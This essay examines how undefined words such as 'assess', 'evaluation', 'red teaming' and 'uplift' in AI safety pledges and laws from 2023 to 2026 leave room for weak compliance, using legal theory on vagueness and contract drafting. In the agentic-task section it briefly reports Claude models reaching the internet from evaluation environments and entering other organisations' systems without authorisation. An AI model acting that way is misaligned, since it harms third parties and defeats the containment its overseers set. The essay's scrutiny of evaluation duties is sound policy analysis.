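# Undefined evaluation terms in AI safety commitments, and whether they let obligations go unmet

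## The commitments and the words in dispute

Since 2023, AI developers have promised governments and the public that they will test, evaluate and assess their most capable models, and some of these promises now have legal force. The wording often leaves open how much work a promise requires. A company that promises to "assess the risks" of a model before deploying it might spend weeks testing the model with outside specialists, or it might hold a meeting and write a memo.

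The commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that people could lose control of it. Developers train these models instead of programming them line by line, and abilities turn up that nobody planned, so a developer has to examine a new model to find out what it can do. "Evaluation" covers any systematic examination of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards.

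A safety framework is a developer's plan for identifying, evaluating and limiting severe risks. METR, a research non-profit that put forward the idea in 2023, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most follow an if-then pattern: the developer names a dangerous capability, evaluates its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model has it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that crosses it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks include commitments on when or how often to evaluate, but only seven include one on elicitation, an evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do.

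The developer publishes some or all of the results in a system card (some companies call it a model card), a report on a model's evaluations and safeguards. The framework is a promise about future models, and the system card is the company's own account of what it did with one of them. An outsider who wants to check whether the company kept its promise often has little information beyond those two documents.

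### The instruments, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises, a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House described one of these promises differently in two documents. In its fact sheet, available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to "internal and external security testing" before release. In the full text, available in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), they commit to "internal and external red-teaming", a search for failures by people or programs that act as adversaries.

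Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new releases within that scope, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted, and intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

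Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a political declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The text, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no legal force. The signatories affirmed that frontier developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through "systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures", but they defined neither testing nor evaluations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met company leaders. They agreed that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

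The most detailed of the voluntary texts is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the large American developers along with others including Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. A few developers had already done so on their own initiative, beginning in September 2023. Four more companies signed the commitments later.

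After Seoul, the summits moved away from the subject. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign (Business Standard, 2025). The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with a declaration that 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and contains no duty to evaluate anything. Companies also made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, which Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described as promises to publish aggregate data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*,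 the signatories kept their choice of evaluation methods open even in these commitments.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to meet obligations around safety testing and incident reporting, according to the news agency AFP in Aletihad (2026). Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company's own wording becomes part of its legal obligations. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect at the start of 2027.

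The newest agreement is again voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, one of them external. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

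The legal status of these texts affects who has the final say on what they mean. A regulator or a court can rule on a phrase in a statute. The Seoul commitments name no one to settle disputes over their wording, so each company interprets its own promise first, and everyone else can only dispute that interpretation.

### Six questions for any evaluation duty

Anyone who carries out an evaluation duty, or checks that someone else did, needs to know what activity the duty requires, who must do it, when, on which model, to what standard, and who must receive the result. A duty can specify one of these points clearly and leave another undefined.

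Take the first numbered commitment from Seoul, in the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies will "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems across the AI lifecycle". This includes an assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Read alone, the sentence gives these answers:

| Question | What the sentence settles | What it leaves open |
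|---|---|---|
| What activity? | An assessment of risks | Whether anyone must run tests on the model |
| By whom? | The company bears the duty | Whether outsiders must take part |
| When? | Before deployment, at the latest | How long before, what counts as deployment, and whether anything must happen before or during training |
| On which model? | Frontier models or systems | Where the frontier stops, and which version of a model |
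| To what standard? | Nothing | How thorough or competent the work must be |
| Reported to whom? | Nothing | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

The signatories agreed to the whole document, and other parts of it narrow the gaps, though they rarely close them.

The companies agreed that an assessment should consider the model's capabilities, the context of its use and how well the safeguards work, and that it should draw on internal and external evaluations, again "as appropriate". They also affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", including internal and external red teaming for severe and novel threats. A company that made no adversarial search would struggle to reconcile that with the document as a whole, but a company could more easily defend a brief search.

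The standard comes from a heading, under which organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". The word "effectively" rules out an assessment done only for show, but it doesn't help distinguish a mediocre assessment from an adequate one.

The companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this excludes from the commitments any model that falls slightly short of the best, however capable it is. The 2023 White House text is narrower still, since a model that only equalled GPT-4 would not have qualified.

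A separate paragraph on reporting commits companies to being publicly transparent unless openness would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share what they can't publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers this passage alongside the words on training in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), whose title is the practical question the two passages raise. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the commitments, and it is usually the company that decides what is appropriate.

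One signatory could spend a month testing the final version of its model, pay outside specialists to attack it and publish what they found. Another could ask three employees to look over the scores of last year's model, judge that the new one is probably similar, and file a note. Both would have assessed risks before deployment. The words "effectively" and "best practices" make the second company's reading the weaker one, but it isn't absurd, and nothing in the numbered commitment plainly excludes it. Interpretive latitude is the range of practices that a wording can plausibly be read to allow, which here includes everything between these two.

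Some of this looseness was deliberate, and there is a decent case for it. The Seoul signatories gave the "evolving state of the science" as the reason their approaches might change, and the companies at the White House in 2023 had described model evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry. If a government had required one particular test in 2024, companies might now be running an obsolete one. In the UK government announcement, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the Seoul text for this flexibility, and Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Both hopes are reasonable, but it's hard to fulfill both completely, because the more freely a company may choose what counts as an assessment, the less an outsider learns from hearing that it made one.

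### Three ways a promise can fail

Complaints that a company has not kept its safety promises tend to run together three different things.

Sometimes the company breaks clear words. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and a company that had published nothing by then had missed the deadline on any reading. METR's list of December 2025, ten months after the summit, includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are not on it. (That doesn't prove that all six published nothing, since METR had to decide what to count as a framework.)

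Sometimes the company does what the words require, but with a weaker practice than readers expected. The imaginary firm with its three employees and its note is an example. Its critics took "assess" to mean something like the other firm's month of testing, but the text never required that.

Sometimes the company also rewrites its framework. The Seoul commitments allow this if the company publicly explains the change and its reasons. All twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, and by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0. A new version may be stricter or laxer. If a company drops a test from its framework in March and releases a model in April without running that test, it has complied with the framework in force, but people who relied on the earlier version may feel cheated.

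Only the case of the weaker practice is mainly about interpretation. When a company misses a plain deadline, everyone agrees on what the words meant, and the remaining questions are whether it published and what happens if it didn't. When a company rewrites its framework, the old and new words may both be clear, and the dispute is over whether it should have been free to change them and whether its reasons were good enough. In the case of the three employees and their note, the company and its critics can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it kept its promise, because they disagree about what "assess" requires.

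The remedies differ too. A sharper definition of "assess" would not have made a late company publish on time, and it would not stop a company from deleting the definition a year later. So even a large number of unmet promises isn't enough to show that unclear wording is to blame.

Real cases can move between these categories. A company accused of skipping an assessment can reply that its note was one, which turns an apparent broken promise into a dispute about what "assessment" means. A company can also publish a weaker version of its framework and call the change a clarification, so readers have to work out what the old words required before they can tell whether anything was lost.

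## Ambiguity, vagueness and discretion in legal drafting

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish vague wording from ambiguous wording, and both from general wording and wording that leaves a choice to the party making the promise. Critics of safety commitments often use "vague" and "ambiguous" interchangeably, but the differences matter because a company that has done very little work has a different defence under each kind of wording.

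### Four kinds of loose wording

Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings. If a developer promises "biannual" evaluations of a model, that can mean twice a year or once every two years, and the first reading requires four times as many evaluations as the second. Both meanings are clear, so a dispute over the wording ends once readers learn which one the developer meant.

Vague wording, such as "thorough testing", has a known meaning but an unclear boundary. Six weeks of testing by a team of specialists is thorough and ten minutes of chatting with the model isn't, but competent people who know all the facts will disagree about some cases in between. Asking the developer what it meant may not help, because it probably had no exact boundary in mind.

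General wording can cover many different things clearly, with no borderline cases among them. If a developer promises "at least one safety test", a multiple-choice quiz on virology and a month-long laboratory trial both clearly count, so a developer that runs only the quiz has kept its promise.

Discretionary language leaves the choice to the party making the promise, as in "we will consult outside experts as appropriate". If the company consults no one, an outsider can still argue that consultation was appropriate. If the wording were "as we consider appropriate", the outsider would have to show something close to bad faith.

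In the Seoul commitment to assess risks, "assess" is general, "effectively" is vague and "as appropriate" is discretionary. The imaginary firm whose three employees filed a note relies mostly on the generality of "assess". The vagueness of "effectively" becomes relevant when a critic objects that the note wasn't effective.

Specialists also confuse vagueness with generality. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, starts from "with all deliberate speed", the US Supreme Court's phrase in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*. Many jurists and economists assume that people can use such vagueness to their advantage. The philosopher Roy Sorensen replied that most arguments for the value of vagueness are really arguments for generality, and that vagueness itself has no function in law. Lanius rejects the claim that vagueness has no function, but Sorensen's point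 about generality is a useful warning for evaluation duties. A government can use general wording to let developers choose their methods and still specify exactly how much work they must do.

### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Better definitions can fix only some of this. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our concepts of things in the world have what he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies.

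Waismann's example was gold. A definition by its spectrum seems as exact as anyone could wish. But suppose somebody found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, and also gave off a new sort of radiation. People would have to decide whether to call it gold, because the definition never dealt with such a thing. (Many philosophers now think gold is an exception, since science can discover what gold really is. That doesn't help with "evaluation", which has no atomic number.)

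In Waismann's view, more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that if "tall" is too vague, people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody knows beforehand what will raise doubts about whether a word applies. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which caused little trouble until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child.

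Something similar can happen to an evaluation duty. A promise to check "the model's answers" for dangerous content was clear enough while chatbots only answered questions. Once the same models could operate a computer, someone had to decide whether a command typed into a terminal is an answer. A drafter who left that out a few years earlier wasn't careless. Ben-Yami fairly criticises Waismann for seeming to think that only definitions set boundaries. Rulings, examples and settled habits set them too, though someone has to make the rulings.

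In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) gave a well-known example of vagueness in law, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, which belong to what Hart called the core of the word's settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes fall in a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Nobody can deduce from the rule whether it covers them, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

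Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, rejected even Hart's claim that a rule's words have a core of settled meaning. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it's far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for. By the same reasoning, a developer that ran a thousand tests, all of them on arithmetic, would have done "extensive testing" in ordinary speech, but anyone who reads a safety commitment for its purpose would say that the promised testing hadn't begun.

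According to Schauer, Hart was arguing against the legal realists, a sceptical school of American lawyers, many of whom he thought had spent too long on difficult appeals. Cases reach appeal courts because they are hard, so people who study only those cases will overestimate how uncertain the law is. The disputes about AI commitments that reach the newspapers are a similarly skewed sample. Much of what companies promised, such as publishing a framework by a certain date, has a core meaning that nobody argues about.

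Endicott (1997) argued in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* that lawmakers can't eliminate even the vagueness they know about. As a result, some of the law's requirements, though not all, are indeterminate, and he suggested more tentatively that this indeterminacy isn't trivial or marginal. He later argued that vague law can be better than precise law. For example, a child neglect law that listed the forbidden acts, such as leaving a child under seven alone for more than forty minutes, would catch some sensible parents and miss cruelties that nobody had thought to list. The word "neglect" would handle both cases better. A fixed list of tests for a new AI model can likewise cover only dangers that somebody has already imagined.

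According to *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, words like "reasonable" may also show more respect for people's intelligence than exact limits do, because people have to think about how to act. But their judgement may differ from that of the officials who enforce the law.

### The cost of deciding now or later

The choice between precise and loose wording is partly a question of money. The usual economic reference is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. A rule fixes the required conduct before people act, while a standard leaves it for someone to judge afterwards. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be one line long and a judge applying a standard may weigh thirty factors.

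A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to study the problem first. But everyone who must follow a standard has to work out what it requires, and a court may have to do that work again in each dispute. Which takes less work overall depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

Suppose a regulator could spend $2 million writing a precise rule for testing new models, after which each release costs $10,000 in legal advice and checking. Or it could spend $100,000 on a rule that requires only "adequate testing", after which each release costs $200,000 in lawyers, experts and argument about what was adequate. These invented figures exclude the testing itself, which costs the same either way.

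| Releases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.04 million | $0.9 million |
| 10 | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 50 | $2.5 million | $10.1 million |

The rule costs an extra $1.9 million to write but saves $190,000 per release, so it breaks even after ten releases if it stays up to date that long. If testing methods change so fast that the regulator has to rewrite the rule after every four releases, the standard stays cheaper indefinitely. This is the economic version of the argument that the science is too young for precise duties. It's a good argument while major releases are few and methods are changing quickly, but it gets weaker as the number of releases grows.

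The figures do not account for mistakes, such as a rule that requires the wrong test and so wastes money on every release. A precise rule also invites creative compliance, or obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

The calculation also assumes that someone eventually decides what the standard requires, as happens in Kaplow's account, though late. With most voluntary pledges, no court or regulator ever rules on whether the testing was adequate. In the example, the pledge would cost $100,000 to write and next to nothing per release, but the saving comes from skipping the work of deciding. Each company decides for itself what "adequate" means, and the next company can ignore its answer, so a pledge can cover fifty releases without anyone learning what it requires. When courts apply a standard, by contrast, they leave precedents that can turn it into something like a rule over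 the years.

Published evaluations and outside criticism can do part of a court's job by giving people something to compare, but they can't oblige a company to accept the comparison. The economic case for standards therefore doesn't apply to pledges unless someone acts as judge.

### Leaving terms open on purpose

In billion-dollar company takeovers, both sides have excellent lawyers and strong reasons to be careful, yet they still choose vague terms. Loose wording therefore isn't always the result of haste or a small budget. Choi and Triantis (2010) tried to explain this choice in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*.

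A "material adverse change" clause lets a buyer abandon a purchase if the target company's condition gets materially worse between signing and closing. The parties could easily replace "material" with a number, such as a certain fall in earnings or in the share price. Lawyers urged them to do so after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, but for the most part they didn't. Pfizer's agreement to buy Wyeth used both precise and vague terms. It barred Wyeth from spending more than $50 million on a stake in another business, but it also required Wyeth to use "reasonable best efforts" to preserve its assets, a much vaguer requirement.

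Choi and Triantis find the usual explanations for vague terms plausible but incomplete. Vague terms save drafting time, and each side can read them the way it wants. Investment bankers may get paid only if the parties sign, so they have little reason to raise awkward questions. A party that proposes exact exit terms may also look as if it expects trouble.

Their own explanation is that the cost of a lawsuit can discourage bad claims while leaving good ones worth bringing, even when courts make mistakes. Suppose a buyer walks away, claiming a material adverse change, and the seller would gain $100 million by enforcing the deal. A lawsuit costs the seller $40 million, and courts decide such cases correctly 70% of the time (these numbers are invented too). If nothing material has changed, the seller can expect to win $70 million on average, which is more than the lawsuit costs, so it sues. If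 something material has changed, the seller can expect only $30 million, which is less than the cost, so it lets the buyer go.

A share-price trigger has no such filter because it costs almost nothing to enforce, so a seller will rely on it even when the price is misleading. But the filter works only if the court is right more often than chance, the seller has to pay before it knows the outcome, and the cost falls in the right range. In the example, the seller would sue in both situations if a lawsuit cost $20 million, and in neither if it cost $80 million.

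Material adverse change clauses matter even when buyers lose in court. At the time Choi and Triantis wrote, no buyer had persuaded the Delaware courts that such a change had occurred. Yet in 2007 the private equity firm Lone Star invoked the clause against Accredited Home Lenders, and the parties settled, cutting the price from about $400 million to $295 million.

This is probably the best defence of deliberate vagueness anyone has offered, but it depends entirely on there being a party that loses money and can sue. Members of the public who hear a developer promise thorough testing have no $100 million claim to bring. Without a lawsuit there is no filter, which leaves the less flattering explanations for the vagueness.

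Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, advises drafters to ask first whether a vague term would bring a material strategic advantage, and to choose it if so. The second question is whether precision would give away confidential information or send a bad signal, which is also a reason to stay vague. Whether the provision is central to what the parties intend to do, a reason for precision, is only the fifth question. This advice is unsurprising because it is meant for lawyers who serve one client. A company's lawyers could give much the same advice about a safety pledge.

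Diplomats call this practice "constructive ambiguity." CIE's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* describes it as adopting a word ambiguous enough for both sides to accept without giving up their contradictory positions. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* traces the technique to Henry Kissinger in the 1970s and argues that it prolonged and eventually doomed the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians.

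Troitskiy takes a more favourable view in *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, arguing that ambiguity can help negotiators close a deal. The examples are the 1990 talks about NATO's expansion, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal, all of which later collapsed or contributed to bitter disputes. Those outcomes don't refute the argument, which is about how negotiations end, because all three did end in some kind of understanding. But a signature on an ambiguous text is weak evidence that the signatories agree.

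Companies can have respectable reasons to leave an AI safety commitment open. One is the immature science that the Seoul signatories cited, and another is the need for agreement. Sixteen companies might never have signed a detailed testing protocol, and a loose text that they all signed may be better than none. Companies also have self-serving reasons. An open commitment brings a company good publicity while leaving it free to use the cheapest practice. It also gives the company a defense against accusations of a breach, as when OpenAI called the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

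Both sets of reasons for vague wording can produce the same text, so readers can't tell the motive from the text alone. Which terms are vague, and how long they stay vague, can help show it. If the reason is immature science, the wording should become more precise as methods settle, and it should already be precise wherever the science isn't in question. Immature science can explain why the Seoul commitments don't name a test, but not why companies share information with their own governments only "as appropriate". Worries about secrecy might explain that, but they are a different excuse and need their own defence.

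### How lawyers settle an unclear term

When a dispute over a term reaches someone with the authority to decide it, they can use established methods of interpretation. The best known are in Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements between the parties, and of later practice that establishes their agreement about the meaning, as the law firm Aceris Law sets out. A term gets a special meaning only if the parties intended one. Article 32 makes other aids, such as the drafting history, secondary.

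An interpreter who applied Article 31 to the Seoul promise would probably find that the firm had broken it. In ordinary speech, the three employees' note might pass as an assessment. The context counts against that reading, because the document containing the promise also refers to best practices and red teaming. So does the purpose, because the signatories wanted to catch severe risks, and a note based on last year's model could hardly reveal a new one.

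But the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the Bletchley Declaration is one. Anyone can still apply its method of interpretation to them, but the result isn't binding. Using the method could also weaken critics' case, because if every signatory treated a short note as an assessment and no government objected, that practice would become evidence of what "assessment" means.

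Courts often read a term in a contract or statute in the special sense used by people in the relevant field. This can settle what an undefined term means, but only if the field has an established usage. AI evaluation is young enough that it may not have one.

If doubt remains after all this, a court may read a contract against the party that drafted it, a principle called *contra proferentem*. The drafter could have been clear and shouldn't benefit from the ambiguity. Courts use the principle mainly for insurance policies and other standard forms, which one side writes and the other can only accept. It has much less force between large companies that negotiated the text.

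Choi and Triantis describe a Delaware case in which the investment firm Cerberus had agreed to buy United Rentals, then offered the $100 million termination fee to get out. The contract was ambiguous about whether United Rentals could demand more, and there was no clear evidence of a common understanding. The court ruled for Cerberus because United Rentals knew or should have known that the buyer believed the fee was its only obligation. Under this principle, a party that knows how the other side reads an ambiguous term and says nothing may be held to that reading. By analogy, a developer that knew the public took "tested before release" to mean tests on the released model couldn't fairly rely on a narrower meaning afterwards.

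The methods apply unevenly to the four kinds of text:

| Method | Contract | Statute | Treaty | Non-binding pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes | As an argument only |
| Context and purpose | Yes, often with outside evidence of what the parties meant | Yes, though judges differ on how much weight purpose has | Yes, under Article 31 | As an argument only |
| Technical usage | Yes, if the parties' trade shares it | Yes, for technical terms | Only if the parties intended it | As an argument only |
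| Reading against the drafter | Yes, as a last resort | No | Rarely, since the parties usually draft together | As an argument, strongest if the company wrote the text alone |
| Who decides | A court or arbitrator | A court, often after a regulator | The states, or a tribunal they accept | Nobody with authority |

California's SB 53 allows penalties against large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks, so a court could one day have to interpret a company's loose wording to decide on a penalty. The court would have reason to read the wording against the company, which drafted it. But courts also hesitate to punish anyone under wording that gave no fair warning, which favours the company. It is an open question which of these considerations should carry more weight.

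## Evaluation, testing, assessment and red teaming

Specialists don't agree on what "evaluation", "testing", "assessment" and "red teaming" mean, so technical usage can't settle what those words require of a developer. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and identifies six schools of AI evaluation, which often work in isolation and use conflicting terms. For example, a developer may use "capability evaluation" to mean finding out whether a model is safe to release, while a firm that wants to buy access to the model may use it to mean finding out whether the model can take over some office work.

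Even a single law can use "evaluation" in two senses. Burden and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to evaluating a model's capabilities to decide whether extra duties apply to its developer, while Article 55 refers to model evaluation as a way to find and reduce risks. A set of exam questions might be enough for the first purpose, but it's a poor way to find out how someone could misuse a model.

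Testing means running a model on chosen inputs or tasks and recording what it does. Someone who reads a model's documentation and writes an opinion has evaluated the model in the broad sense but hasn't tested it.

The industry's own usage is narrower. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, which all signed the Seoul commitments, founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines an evaluation as a structured test of what a model can do in some field, and an assessment as usually consisting of several evaluations followed by an analysis of the results. A critic of the imaginary firm whose three employees filed a note could therefore argue that "assess", as the industry uses it, implies running tests. The firm would reply that the definition includes the word "usually" and was published eleven months after the Seoul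 commitments.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts evaluations by method (benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials) and by purpose. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, while a safeguard evaluation measures how much harmful help the model still gives with them in place.

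A developer could truthfully report that "we evaluated the model for biological risk and found no cause for concern" whether it tested the model with or without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses every question about pathogens, the developer learns that the refusals work against those questions, but not what information the model could provide if it didn't refuse. That matters a great deal if somebody steals the model or finds a way around the refusals.

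### Benchmarks and agentic tasks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, which lets evaluators compare models with little effort. In a good benchmark run, the questions are hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and the evaluators phrase each question in several ways and check that none have leaked into the training data. They also distinguish refusals from ignorance, because a model that declines to answer a biology question may get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. In a bad run, the developer uses a public quiz that the model saw in training, or one on which every recent model already scores near the top.

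Some specialists use "evaluation" to mean little more than this. STREAM, a framework for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological threats, focuses on benchmarks and explicitly excludes randomized trials, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

In an agentic task, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a test network, and record how far it gets. A strong version uses a realistic network, good tools and many attempts, while a weak one might be a single attempt at a toy problem.

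Suppose a model can break into the network on 20% of attempts. An evaluator who lets it try once has an 80% chance of missing the ability, compared with 11% for one who lets it try ten times. If both miss it, both will write that the model didn't complete the task. Realistic tests also carry risks. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

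### Red teaming

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers, and is most often done by dedicated teams that use adversarial methods.

"Often" and "most often" describe what is customary, so the definition does not strictly require a team or adversarial methods. A developer that used a script to send 500 harmful requests to a model would have made a structured effort to find flaws, though many specialists would call that a benchmark.

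President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as defunct. Even while in force, it applied mainly to the government. But its definition of red teaming is still in use, because the Frontier Model Forum borrowed it almost word for word. The Forum added that red teaming usually differs from other evaluations in how closely it simulates a particular attacker.

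In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University studied what people were doing under the name of red teaming. They examined 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They compared the purpose of each exercise, the version of the model, the evaluators and their resources, and what happened to the results.

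The six red-teaming exercises differed in almost every respect. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or visitors to a hacker conference, and some were language models that attacked a model automatically. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced evaluators spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Evaluators with so little time tended to repeat whatever attack was easy, so the harder risks could go untested. Some exercises had a specific target, such as national security risks, but more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Only half of the exercises resulted in published, specific examples of what the model had done wrong, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

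Feffer and colleagues asked in their subtitle whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater", and their answer fell between the two. In all six cases, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they considered evaluations of this kind necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. But they argued that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", because it reassures regulators without giving them anything concrete. This is fair as a criticism of the definitions, but it is dated and incomplete as evidence about practice, because the cases are from 2023 or earlier and the companies had disclosed only part of what they did.

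Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI developers have narrowed red teaming to a search for flaws in finished models. The military used red teaming to question plans, and Majumdar et al. want red teams to start before a system exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They did no new survey, but their argument broadens the term further, to include early work that the executive order's definition wouldn't cover.

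Disclosure of evaluation results also seems to have remained limited. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, which found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

### Human uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can do. Evaluators might randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only web search, then ask both groups to complete steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference in success rates estimates the extra risk from the model. This is a more direct measure than a benchmark, because a model can do well on a biology exam and still be of little use to a beginner doing lab work.

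Small studies can mislead. Suppose each group has ten people, and four succeed with the model and two without it, so the model appears to double the success rate. If the model made no difference and the same six people would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 31% of the time. With a hundred people in each group and the same success rates, that probability falls well below 1%. A company that promised an "uplift study" without specifying its size could run either one.

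The volunteers can also spoil a study, for instance if members of the control group secretly use an AI model at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for avoiding such problems. It also shows that leading organisations contradict one another about what "uplift" means. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors who use AI to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and in a 2024 document used it to mean the change in performance between versions of a model, which can be measured without human subjects.

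### Risk assessment and audit

A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. It may or may not rest on testing. Part of it has to be done by analysis rather than testing, because no test of a model can show how many people want to make a weapon or whether they could buy the materials.

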